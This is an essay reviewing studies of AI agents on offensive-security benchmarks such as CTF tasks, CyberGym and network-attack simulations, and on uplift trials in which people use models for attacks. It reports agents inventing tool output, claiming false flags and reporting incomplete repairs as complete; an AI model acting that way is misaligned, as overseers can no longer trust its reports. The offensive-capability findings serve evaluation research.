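Repairing a database server might take an agent twenty commands. If each command has a 95 percent chance of being right, and all twenty have to be right, the repair succeeds with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent. Now suppose the agent sees every error and can retry each failed step once, again with a 95 percent chance of getting it right. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which has probability $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, so the repair succeeds with probability $0.9975^{20}$, or about 95 percent. The improvement comes from seeing the errors and retrying, since the model knows no more about databases in the second case.

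The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, that a failed try does no damage, and that every error is visible. If the agent notices only half of its errors, each step succeeds with probability $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.5 \times 0.95 \approx 0.974$, and the chance of completing the repair drops to about 59 percent. The retry also has to differ from the first try, because an agent that has the wrong name for a service will fail again if it sends the same command.

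Agents fairly often repeat the same tool call. In the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, institutes from eight countries and the European Commission tested how agents behave. In one part of the exercise, they ran two openly released models, labeled E and F, on CTF tasks. Model E made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 28.9 percent of its attempts, and Model F did so in 12.4 percent.

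An agent with tools can also fail to notice its errors. *EnIGMA*, a paper about an agent for CTF tasks, describes models that write a tool's reply themselves and carry on without running anything, which the paper calls "soliloquizing". Other agents stop too early because they wrongly conclude that they have finished. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source systems for penetration testing (authorized attacks that look for weaknesses). Eight of them reported a false flag on at least one task, often because they mistook similar-looking text for the real flag.

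### Cryptography with and without Python

One of the most direct comparisons is in a bachelor's thesis, *Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Iordache, 2026). Iordache gave three models 15 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks about breaking encryption. Each model attempted each task three times under each of three conditions. In the first, it could read the task's files but had to work everything out in words. In the second, it could also write and run Python programs, using only Python's standard library. In the third, it could install any software and use the internet, though not to look up solutions. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

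| | No tools | Python | Python, internet and any software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6.7 | 40.0 | 24.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | 4.4 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 4.4 | 48.9 | 53.3 |
| All three | 5.2 | 43.0 | 39.3 |

With Python, the number of successes rose from 7 out of 135 attempts to 58. Iordache concludes that the models knew how to attack these ciphers but couldn't carry out the attacks without running code. On one task with a home-made cipher, all nine attempts failed without tools and all nine succeeded with Python, which fits this explanation well. A Python interpreter doesn't come with instructions for breaking a cipher, so the models must have worked out the method from what they knew and from the task's files. But no model solved the three tasks on stream ciphers and hash functions under any condition.

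The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from feedback. Python reports errors, but it also does exact arithmetic, and 36 of the 51 additional successes were on tasks involving RSA, an encryption method that uses very large numbers. A model without tools is likely to get arithmetic on such numbers wrong. A further condition, in which the model writes one program and never sees its output, would have separated the two effects.

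The gain also depends on the choice of tasks, because Iordache picked ones where tools seemed likely to help. Nearly all the failures in the Python condition were attempts that exceeded the five-minute time limit, so more time might have increased the gain.

### Project Naptime

A comparison can also change several things at once. In Project Naptime, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, retested models on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. In Meta's version, the model received the full source code of a small program and had to reply with an input that would make the program fail. It could not run the program or write down its reasoning. Meta's researchers concluded that language models were still far from doing well on such tasks.

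Glazunov and Brand gave the models a source-code browser, a Python interpreter, and a debugger, which shows what is happening inside a running program. The models could write out their reasoning and take up to 16 steps, and a separate program checked each solution. The best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests, where an input has to overrun the memory reserved for it. It rose from 0.24 to 0.76 on the advanced memory corruption tests, where the program has to crash.

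Much of these increases came from causes other than the tools. The results for GPT-4 Turbo, which achieved both new top scores, show some of the separate contributions. The last column gives results for a corrected version of the crash tests. Some of the original programs had a check that stopped them at an unexpected character, so a model could "crash" them without finding the intended flaw.

| GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, corrected |
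|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| With crash detector, one attempt | – | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Without tools, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The crash detector is software that stops a program as soon as it misuses memory. It doubled the score on the original crash tests without helping the model, because it caught errors that had gone unnoticed. The third-row scores for the two sets of crash tests were also measured with it.

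On the buffer overflow tests, tools were far more useful than extra attempts. A single attempt with Naptime scored 0.71, while 20 attempts without it scored 0.20. The benchmark gives half credit for an input of roughly the right length. Every success without tools earned only this half credit, so more attempts would not have raised the score much above 0.50.

In the crash tests, by contrast, Naptime added only 0.04 to the score for a single attempt with the detector in place (0.06 on the corrected tests). Over 20 attempts, it raised the score from 0.42 to 0.76 (0.32 to 0.55 on the corrected tests). Glazunov and Brand had found that models rarely explore several ideas well in one session, so they ran separate sessions. This works because a program can check every answer, but an office repairing its database server can't restore it and start again after each of twenty failed attempts.

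Even these figures don't isolate the effect of the tools, because Naptime also lifted the ban on written reasoning. The benefit also depended on the model. Across 20 attempts at the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 without tools and 0.21 with them, while the newer GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.20 to 1.00. Glazunov and Brand think that smaller models have trouble combining many tool calls reliably. But the prompt also didn't mention that the program had a flaw to exploit. When they added a sentence saying so, the score of another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

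All of these models are now old, so the scores are little evidence of what current models can do. The experiment is still a useful warning about closed-book tests, because without tools, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo looked almost equally bad at finding buffer overflows.

### When one tool can replace another

In the joint exercise, both models started with a tool for running shell commands and a tool for running Python. The testers then removed one of the two tools from the scaffold. The shell and Python both stayed installed on the machine, and the prompt still listed the removed tool. Each model attempted each of 40 Cybench tasks and 79 InterCode-CTF tasks ten times.

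Model E's success rate fell most when it lost the shell tool, while Model F's changed little whichever tool was missing. Both models soon worked around the missing tool by running shell commands from inside Python programs or starting Python from the shell. Without the shell tool, Model E also used a text-editing tool about seven times as often, and Model F about twice as often.

It is unclear how much performance Model E lost. The exercise's statistical analysis, which accounted for both models and all the other variations, found no significant effect from removing a tool. Removing the Python tool had a clearer effect on token use, which rose on InterCode-CTF by 604 million for Model E and 372 million for Model F. The report describes Model F's increase as 120-fold, but that would mean it had previously used only about 4,000 tokens per attempt, which is hard to believe because attempts often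 ran to dozens of messages.

The small effect doesn't show that tools are unimportant, because each tool could start the other, so the models had lost very little. The testers suggest removing Python from the machine in future tests, or preventing Python from running shell commands.

A new tool makes more difference when no other tool can do the same job. *EnIGMA* added tools for interactive programs, such as a debugger or a connection to a server, which stay open and wait for the next instruction instead of finishing after one command. The additions reportedly improved results substantially on 390 CTF tasks from four benchmarks. They included interface changes as well as new tools, so the overall gain can't be credited to the debugger alone.

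More tools do not always help. Peng and colleagues found that CyberStrikeAI, a system with a large collection of security tools, scored about as well with a reduced set as with the full one. Agents without a specialized tool often wrote Python code to do the job, although this worked less well on hard tasks. Two general coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, scored 72 and 69 with only simple instructions, better than most of the systems built for penetration testing.

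In the third condition of Iordache's experiment, the models could install any software. Claude 4.5 Haiku did much worse in this condition, apparently because it struggled to manage the installations. On one RSA task, however, the three models together went from one success in nine attempts to eight, because they could install a library with a ready-made function for finding prime numbers. Across all 15 tasks, a single attempt was less likely to succeed with unrestricted access than with Python alone, but the models solved ten tasks at least once, compared with nine with Python alone.

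### Turning a plan into exact commands

A model can have a sensible plan and still be unable to write the commands for it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built a toolkit called Incalmo to address this problem in simulated attacks on networks. The model describes its next step in general terms, and Incalmo converts the description into specific commands. The researchers tested six language models on ten simulated networks, most with 25 to 50 machines.

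Without the Incalmo toolkit, no model completed an attack on any of the networks. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 3.5, which stole a single file. With Incalmo, models fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four others. They received little guidance beyond a description of the toolkit, the scenario and the goal.

This suggests that the models could often choose a reasonable next step but failed to carry it out, much as the models in KaliBench often chose the right program but got its options wrong. However, Incalmo may do more than translate, because its tools contain its developers' knowledge of how to carry out general instructions, and the developers built some of those tools with these scenarios in mind. The simulated networks also had no active defenses, and the attacks used known weaknesses. Recent cyber range tests are a better guide to what current models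 can do without such help.

Peng and colleagues found a similar gap in tasks involving publicly known vulnerabilities. In about 57 percent of the attempts they examined, the agent identified the right vulnerability but couldn't construct a working attack.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 350 reported problems in real software projects. The model GLM 5.1, running in a scaffold called OpenClaw, first had to write its changes as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and add, with correct line numbers and surrounding text. The agent solved 19.3 percent of the tasks, and 69.1 percent of its patches could not be applied. When the same model and scaffold edited the files directly and the researchers' software produced the patch, the success rate rose to 71.2 percent.

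Most of the failures in the first version of the test therefore had little to do with understanding the software. Someone who saw only the 19.3 percent score could easily have concluded that the model was bad at fixing bugs.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

To separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, Zheng and colleagues ran every scaffold with the same three models. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. It leaves out a seventh scaffold, which an automatic method had improved using the same tasks.

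| | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1 | 62.8 | 81.7 | 18.9 |
| OpenClaw | 71.2 | 60.9 | 79.8 | 18.9 |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7 | 58.3 | 76.1 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1 | 56.8 | 76.5 | 19.7 |
| nanobot | 68.7 | 52.5 | 79.6 | 27.1 |
| GenericAgent | 62.9 | 38.5 | 71.5 | 33.0 |
| **Gap between scaffolds** | 10.2 | 24.3 | 10.2 | |

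Scores differed by 18 to 33 points between models, depending on the scaffold, and by 10 to 24 points between scaffolds, depending on the model. Hermes Agent was the best scaffold for all three models, but the choice of scaffold mattered much more with Qwen, the weakest model.

An earlier abstract of *Claw-SWE-Bench* gave a gap of 29.4 points for the choice of model and 27.4 for the choice of scaffold. The current version of *Claw-SWE-Bench* no longer contains these figures, but *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still cites them. They do not establish that the two choices matter almost equally, because they came from different comparisons, one with nine models in a single scaffold and the other with five scaffolds and two models.

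The gap between the best and worst result also depends heavily on which scaffolds and models the researchers included. Without GenericAgent, the gaps between scaffolds in the table shrink to 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6 points. Adding a very poor model would make the choice of model look more important. There is therefore no general figure for how much of an agent's performance comes from its scaffold.

Part of the score may also come from how well a model and a scaffold fit together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, measure this with

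$$\Delta_{m,h} = v_{m,h} - v_{m,\cdot} - v_{\cdot,h} + v_{\cdot,\cdot}.$$

Here $v_{m,h}$ is the result for model $m$ with scaffold $h$, and a dot stands for an average over all models or all scaffolds. If the model and the scaffold each added a fixed number of points, $\Delta$ would be zero for every pair. Zhang and colleagues apply the formula to the share of attempts that end properly, but it also works for success rates.

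In the table above, Qwen averages 55.0 percent across the six scaffolds, GenericAgent averages 57.6 percent across the three models, and the average of all the results is 67.2 percent. If the two contributions added up, Qwen with GenericAgent would score $55.0 + 57.6 - 67.2 = 45.4$ percent. It scores 38.5 percent, about 7 points lower. That difference comes from the combination of model and scaffold, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

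Other recent comparisons differ on how much the scaffold matters. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored between 0.30 and 0.57 on Terminal-Bench 4, depending on the scaffold. Claude Code, the model developer's own scaffold, ranked second there and first on another benchmark. In *WildClawBench* (2026), MiMo V2 Pro's score differed by 18 points between two scaffolds. But Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of at most 8 points when they ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. The scaffolds differed much more in efficiency, with some using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. An agent with a limited number of tokens could therefore solve far fewer tasks in one scaffold than in another, even if the two score about the same when tokens are plentiful.

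The way an agent fails provides further evidence. Zhang and colleagues count an attempt as a valid completion if the agent stops normally and leaves something that can be graded, whether or not it is correct. An agent that completes every attempt and gets 40 percent right has the same overall success rate as one that completes only half its attempts and gets 80 percent of those right. The second agent may be better at the tasks but need a more reliable way to finish. Its scaffold isn't necessarily responsible, since a different model might finish reliably in the same scaffold. In Zhang and colleagues' 52,168 recorded attempts, the ranking of scaffolds changed with the model and the benchmark.

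The test environment can also affect the score. Zheng and colleagues found that some of their software projects still contained the official fixes in their version history, where an agent with a shell could look them up. After they removed this history, the score of one model, Opus 4.7, fell by 8 points. In a comparison with and without tools, those points would have looked like a benefit of the shell.

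Mistakes in the environment can lower scores too. In the joint exercise, a search of the records found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or unavailable services, in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts on InterCode-CTF and 13 percent of Model E's. The instructions for one task were to use a file called `encrypt.txt`, but the file was actually named `encrypt.py`. The testers blame that error for four failures in one agent's ten attempts, although the agent could have found the right name by listing the directory.

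## Comparisons that add written information to an agent with tools

An administrator could give an agent several kinds of text to help it repair the office's database server. A general method, such as a guide to diagnosing database failures, applies to many servers. A description of the fault, such as "the service stopped working after an update changed the permissions on its data directory", applies only to this one. A hint gives the next step, such as checking those permissions. The agent can also run commands and open manual pages, so the text helps only to the extent that it adds to what the agent would have found without it.

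### General methods

Developers often package general methods as skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts and examples, that an agent can load while it works. *STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues, 2026) tested similar documents. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 CTF tasks three times with each set of documents, for 180 attempts in total. The sets ranged from 55 lines to 4,147, and the agent's tools stayed the same.

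| Written guidance | Tokens | Solved, all 15 tasks | Solved, six harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tools only | 591 | 35 of 45 (77.8%) | 8 of 18 |
| Lessons from earlier sessions | 12,865 | 37 of 45 (82.2%) | 10 of 18 |
| Templates for common weaknesses | 17,253 | 38 of 45 (84.4%) | 11 of 18 |
| Lessons, templates and an overview | 36,001 | 39 of 45 (86.7%) | 12 of 18 |

Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, reanalyzed these attempts as a test of skills. The agent scored 8.9 points higher with the longest set of documents than with the shortest, but the difference is not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −6.8 to +24.6 points). The agent solved 77.8 percent of attempts without guidance, so it could have gained at most 22.2 points, and the interval covers everything from moderate harm to the removal of every failure.

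Fifteen tasks are too few to show that the documents had no effect. The agent solved nine of them on every attempt under every condition, so only the other six could show a difference. On those six, the success rate rose from 44 to 67 percent. That is a large gain if real, but with 18 attempts per condition it could easily be due to chance. The agent solved one task only with the longest set of documents, which added three successes. On another task, successes fell from three to one with the longest set.

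If the true success rates were the ones observed, an experiment would need about 290 independent attempts per condition, instead of 45, to have an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so adding tasks would help more than repeating the same ones.

Chacko and colleagues suggest that the documents added little because the agent already got good feedback. Its tools quickly returned results in a fixed format, the same action gave the same result each time, and a correct flag confirmed success. An agent with this feedback can correct its mistakes without a written procedure. They predict that written guidance would help more if the same tools returned unstructured text.

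The experiment can't test this prediction, because the tools and their feedback never changed. Chacko and colleagues acknowledge that the high starting score is another possible explanation. Some of the tools also contained procedures, so the people who built them had already supplied some of the method, as with the Incalmo toolkit. The agent solved one task within about three minutes under every condition because a tool had a function that fitted the problem directly.

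One task suggests that feedback may show an agent that its approach isn't working without showing it which approach to use instead. The agent had to recover a PIN from small differences in how long a program took to respond. It failed in all six attempts without the templates, and Hugglestone and colleagues report that it fell back on a method that ignores timing. With the templates, which covered timing, it succeeded in three of six attempts.

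### Skills outside this experiment

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains. Across 87 tasks in eight fields, skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. All 18 combinations of model and scaffold improved, by 4 to 26 points. On the seven cybersecurity tasks, the pass rate rose from 29.5 to 48.4 percent, the third-largest gain of any field. These agents could also run commands in a terminal and read the results, so the skills helped even when the agents had feedback. They also had more room to improve than the agent that started at 77.8 percent.

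But the benchmark's developers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so their average probably overstates how much skills help with ordinary work.

With three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills before starting. Pass rates fell 8 to 12 points below the rates without skills, while skills written by people raised the same agents' rates by 18 to 25 points. Sometimes the agent never opened the files it had written, used up effort writing them, or followed instructions that were wrong but stated with confidence. A model writing its own guide can reorganize what it knows but can't add conventions it never learned.

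### Retrieved knowledge and better tools

The CTFKnow researchers built CTFAgent to improve on an existing agent, adding text and tools at the same time. Its retrieval system searched a database of knowledge from CTF write-ups. When the agent opened a program's code, the system supplied the two most closely related pieces of knowledge. When the agent proposed an approach, the system searched again for advice on carrying it out. CTFAgent also had a better decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into readable code, and could interact with a server in real time.

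Ji and colleagues removed the retrieval system and the improved tools in turn, and tested each version of the agent on the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks. They also recorded whether the agent found a valid approach, even if it did not finish the task.

| | Found a valid approach | Solved the task | Share of valid approaches completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFAgent | 82 | 73 | 89% |
| Without retrieved knowledge | 76 | 59 | 78% |
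| Without improved tools | 69 | 61 | 88% |
| Existing agent | 48 | 39 | 81% |

An agent with the improved tools solved 14 more tasks when it also had retrieved knowledge, and an agent with retrieved knowledge solved 12 more when it also had the improved tools. These two gains need not add up to the full gain of 34 over the old agent, because the old agent differed in other ways. It solved nothing after its fourth round of interaction, while CTFAgent could continue for 30 rounds. Each version attempted each task only once, so the difference of two tasks between the gains means little.

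Ji and colleagues' counts suggest that the improved tools mainly helped the agent find valid approaches, while retrieval also helped it carry them out. Without the improved tools, the agent found 13 fewer valid approaches but completed almost the same share of them. By comparison, removing retrieval led it to find six fewer and complete a smaller share. Ji and colleagues instead conclude that the tools mainly helped the agent carry out an approach once it had found one. The pattern in the counts makes sense if a readable version of a program makes its flaw easier to see, and a written example then shows how to use that flaw. GPT-4 Turbo, the model inside CTFAgent, had supplied only about half the answers to CTFKnow's open questions, so being shown a method could help it a lot.

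The ablation doesn't cleanly separate text from tools. The improved tools came with written tips for common difficulties, so the version without retrieval still received some written guidance. For example, an agent that started working through low-level instructions too soon got a tip to look at the decompiled code first. The 14 tasks therefore measure the effect of the retrieval system rather than of all the text.

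On the harder NYU collection of 200 tasks, the full system solved 18, the version without retrieval 13, and the version without improved tools 8. Removing the improved tools hurt more than removing retrieval there, but the counts are small. Retrieval also sometimes misled the agent by supplying knowledge about a different situation.

### Descriptions of a particular flaw

The best measurements of how much a description helps an agent come from CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known memory-safety flaws in 188 open-source projects. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ask an agent to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. The agent can run the program on its input, read the result and try again. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 with four amounts of information, each including everything in the rows above it.

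| Information given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Source code of the vulnerable version | 3.5% |
| Written description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| Record of where the program crashes | 13.1% |
| The repair and the repaired source code | 17.1% |

Descriptions with a median length of 24 words nearly tripled the success rate. In one successful attempt, the description named the faulty function and the condition that made it fail. The agent searched the source code for that name and found a sample file of the right type. Feedback from the program showed that the agent's first input hadn't caused a crash, so it changed the input, and the second one worked.

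Part of the increase occurs because the description identifies the flaw that the benchmark counts. An agent with only the source code may look for any flaw, but it gets credit only for the one that the repair fixed. If it finds a different flaw, the attempt counts as a failure, so 3.5 percent may understate its ability to find flaws unaided.

Even when given the repair, GPT-4.1 failed on 83 percent of the tasks. Besides understanding the flaw, the agent has to construct a file that the program accepts and that reaches the faulty code. Success was much less common when the known working input was long.

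Newer models score much higher. Tech Jacks Solutions, which collects published results, lists 83.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a result Anthropic reported in April 2026 from a single attempt at each of 1,507 tasks. The highest score in the original study was 22.0 percent, on a sample of 300 tasks. Wang and colleagues' public leaderboard ranks agents given the description, so higher scores there don't show whether newer models depend on it less. The comparison of all four amounts of information used only GPT-4.1. A stronger model might find more of the flaws without help, or it might make better use of the same 24-word description.

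An earlier and better-known comparison showed a much larger difference. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang and colleagues (2024) reported that an agent using GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities (87 percent) when it had their published descriptions, and 1 of 15 (7 percent) when it didn't.

A sample of 15 vulnerabilities is too small to support a general success rate, because a different 15 could have given a very different figure. But the drop is too large to put down to chance, since the agent exploited at least 12 of them only when it had the description. In CyberGym, the description added about 6 points, and the difference is probably due more to the tasks than to the text. GPT-4 could evidently exploit most of the 15 vulnerabilities once it knew what they were, while GPT-4.1 still failed on most of CyberGym's flaws when given the description.

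### Hints about the next step

Cybench is designed partly to measure the effect of hints. Its guided form divides each task into subtasks, so the agent knows what to work out next. In the unguided form, the agent has to work out the steps from the task description to the flag itself.

That comparison is no longer informative for the strongest models. LLM Stats' *CyBench* page lists Claude Mythos Preview at 100 percent without guidance, so hints cannot raise its score. The only other model on the page, Grok-4.1 Thinking, is at 39 percent, so hints could still help weaker models. In CyberGym, the crash record is a similar hint because it points to a place in the code. Adding it raised GPT-4.1's score by 3.7 points.

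Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested hints about a flaw's location on more recent systems. They prepared five software environments with flaws that had no published solutions. Four involved flaws the researchers had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately that nobody had yet fixed. The fifth was a variant of a protocol they built for the test. In separate tasks, agents had to exploit the flaw or repair it, and the researchers' programs scored the results from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Some agents received a hint about where in the source code to look.

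The hints raised average repair scores by between 0.11 and 0.19 in three environments and made no difference in the other two. In a separate experiment with GPT-6 Sol, Heldt and colleagues could compare nine pairs of repair attempts, each with and without the hint. The attempt with the hint did better in one pair, and the other eight tied. In seven pairs of attacks, the attempt with the hint did better in one, worse in two and the same in four. These samples are too small to establish whether hints help or harm. Ties are also hard to interpret, because the agent may have found the right place without the hint, or failed even though it knew the place.

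In the repair that did improve, both agents stopped the original attack, but only the agent with the hint also blocked the other attacks in the test while keeping the program working. It scored 1 and the other agent scored 0.

### Recall of published solutions

An agent that reproduces a known flaw may be drawing on a published account in its training data, and a description of the flaw could help by prompting the model to recall that account. Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing each model's success on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Three of the four models did about equally well on both. The fourth, GPT-4.1, reproduced 9.7 percent of the older flaws and 5.6 percent of the newer ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

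Given only source code, GPT-4.1 reproduced 5 of the 142 newer flaws, or 3.5 percent, the same as its rate for the whole benchmark. With the description, it reproduced 8. The description nearly tripled its success overall but added only three successes on the newer flaws, which it could not have read about in training. One would expect this if descriptions worked partly by prompting recall, although three tasks are far too few to establish it.

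Recalling a published solution can't explain how an agent finds a flaw that nobody has reported. Wang and colleagues gave agents the source code for the latest versions of 431 projects, with no description of any flaw, and confirmed the results by hand. GPT-5 found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities and GPT-4.1 found 7, including four that both models found. The agents had 1,748 programs to search, so successes were rare.

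A newer study by Heldt and colleagues provides similar evidence, since the flaws it used had no public solutions either. The four systems that used Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3 averaged between 0.52 and 0.60 on attacks, while the other three averaged between 0.04 and 0.13. The four stronger attackers did worse on repairs, where no system averaged more than 0.32. The scores include partial credit, so an average of 0.60 doesn't mean that an agent succeeded 60 percent of the time.

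Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 publicly disclosed flaws. The best, which used GPT-5.5, succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs. The gap between these results and the scores on unpublished flaws is not a reliable measure of the effect of recall, because the models and scoring rules were different and the agents also received a crash report for each disclosed flaw. Heldt and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of disclosure from these differences or from the difficulty of the tasks.

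The unpublished set has other limits. The researchers chose software they knew well, so the five environments are not a representative sample. Although no solution is public, the training data may still have included something relevant, such as a description of a similar mistake in another program. A model that used it would be applying general knowledge to a new case rather than remembering the answer. The researchers have also withheld the code and the agents' records because the flaws may still be open to attack, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but can't easily repeat the tests.

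### Information an agent can't easily observe

The evidence is strongest for descriptions of the particular problem. Descriptions with a median length of 24 words clearly helped on CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, while the effect of 36,000 tokens of general guidance, tested on 15 tasks, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But none of these studies compared a general method, a description and a hint using the same agent and tasks, so the ranking is tentative. The SkillsBench results also show that a general method can help a great deal when it contains something the model doesn't know.

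A good description saves the agent a search. An agent with a terminal can read an error message, but it may not have time to examine a median of more than 1,100 source files for one missing check. It needs general advice less, because the model has often read it already. When Heldt and colleagues replaced a general instruction to review a repair with a more structured one, eight of nine pairs tied and one improved.

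The quality of feedback also depends on the test that produces it. In the unpublished environments, agents reported complete repairs in 12 cases with known scores, but 9 of those repairs earned less than full credit. In their experiments with repeated attacks, Heldt and colleagues examined 524 periods in which a defending agent had stopped the original attack, and another attack still worked in 92 of them. An agent that sees the first attack fail may reasonably conclude that its repair is complete, unless someone has told it what else the repair must withstand.

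The office's database server can pose the same problem. An agent can discover that the service listens on one port while the other computers try to connect to another. Changing either setting will fix the mismatch, and a connection test will succeed either way. If the administrator deliberately moved the service to a new port last week, the right repair is to change the setting on the other computers, and a sentence from the administrator would tell the agent so.

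## Trials in which people carry out the model's advice

A model without tools can still change a computer if someone types what it suggests. In the office example, an employee who runs the suggested command on the server and pastes the output back into the chat takes the place of both the scaffold and the tools. According to He and colleagues, early systems for penetration testing worked this way, with the model reasoning about strategy and a human operator running the commands and relaying the results.

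People relay information less reliably than software does. A scaffold can return a command's exact output, but an employee may report only that "it says something about space" and leave out which disk is full. An employee can also notice things that don't appear in any command's output, such as an unplugged cable, and can refuse to delete the only backups. Because what the person notices, does and decides affects the result, these trials measure how well the person and the model perform together.

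These trials usually measure uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm with a model, beyond what conventional tools already allow. According to a review on PREreview, the paper calls for experiments that compare a person alone, a model alone, and the two together. Testing the model alone is useful when the answer is text, but it would add nothing for the database repair, where a model without tools would score zero.

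*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without access to models on biology tasks that people do at a computer. Those with access were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Yet the models often did better alone than the novices who used them. The novices evidently didn't ask for some of what the models could have told them, or didn't use it.

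### Meta's trial in 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Meta's Llama 3 405B could help people break into practice systems. Half of the 62 volunteers, all Meta employees, were experts in offensive security. The other half had technical backgrounds but were not security experts. Each volunteer spent an hour on one system with a search engine but no language model, then an hour on a different system of similar difficulty with the model available as a chatbot. The researchers counted how many phases of an attack each person completed, from surveying the network to gaining higher privileges on a machine.

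With the model, the novices completed 22 percent more phases and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6 percent fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished every phase with or without the model. One expert said the model was good at evaluating possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits to try. Similarly, models tested on KaliBench usually picked the right program and then got its options wrong.

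Everyone used the model in the second hour, so the trial can't separate the model's effect from the effect of practice. Novices probably learn more from an hour of practice than experts do, so the observed pattern, in which novices improved and experts did not, could have appeared even if the model was useless. Other problems would have reduced the model's measured benefit. Some sessions ran into scheduled meetings, and some volunteers hesitated to interrupt the model's long replies. In one exchange the model took 37 seconds to write a reply about a printer. At that speed, it could write at most 97 replies in an hour, even if the volunteer spent no time reading them or typing commands.

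Llama 3 405B is now an old model, and the trial could have detected only a large effect.

### A randomized trial with newer chatbots

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, avoided the problem of practice by giving a randomly chosen half of their 157 participants access to AI models and the other half none. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial from RAND, a research organization, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete operation against a practice system.

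Access to a model generally had no significant effect on whether participants completed a whole chain. Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains, with or without a model. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with a model was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among participants with technical backgrounds.

A gain of 18 percentage points would matter if it were real, but a trial with 40 novices in each group can hardly establish one. If 48 percent of the novices with a model finished and 30 percent of those without one did, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +39 points. The result would be compatible with no benefit, and also with a benefit twice as large as the one observed.

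Novices benefited most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning the model gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without helping equally at every step. This fits the evidence from closed-book tests, since a beginner's first questions are often about general knowledge. But fewer people reach the later questions, so a trial is also less likely to detect a benefit there.

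Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with a model than without one, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were not significant either. They also exclude everyone who failed, so the groups being compared are no longer fully randomized. If a model helps some slow participants finish who would otherwise have failed, their times make the assisted group look slower.

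Half of the participants with access to the models had a request refused, and 40 percent of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured what people could get from the products, which may be less than the models had learned.

### Help from code that a model wrote

A smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift*, did find a significant gain. Che, Poveda and colleagues gave 38 novices eight kinds of attack task, each divided into steps. Across 101 attempts, participants who had code written by mid-2025 models got 0.88 steps further on average than those who had only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

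When the researchers treated each of the eight tasks as a separate result, the gain was no longer significant. In that analysis, a randomly chosen participant with the code had about a 59 percent chance of doing better than a randomly chosen one without it, with an interval of 46 to 72 percent, where 50 percent means no difference. The first analysis is good evidence that the code helped with these eight tasks, but eight tasks are too few to establish much about others.

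Weaker participants gained more. Among people who did tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 percent of the gap to the best performers. Some of this gain may be regression to the mean. If the researchers ranked people by their unaided work, the bottom group included some who had had bad luck and would tend to do better the next time even without help.

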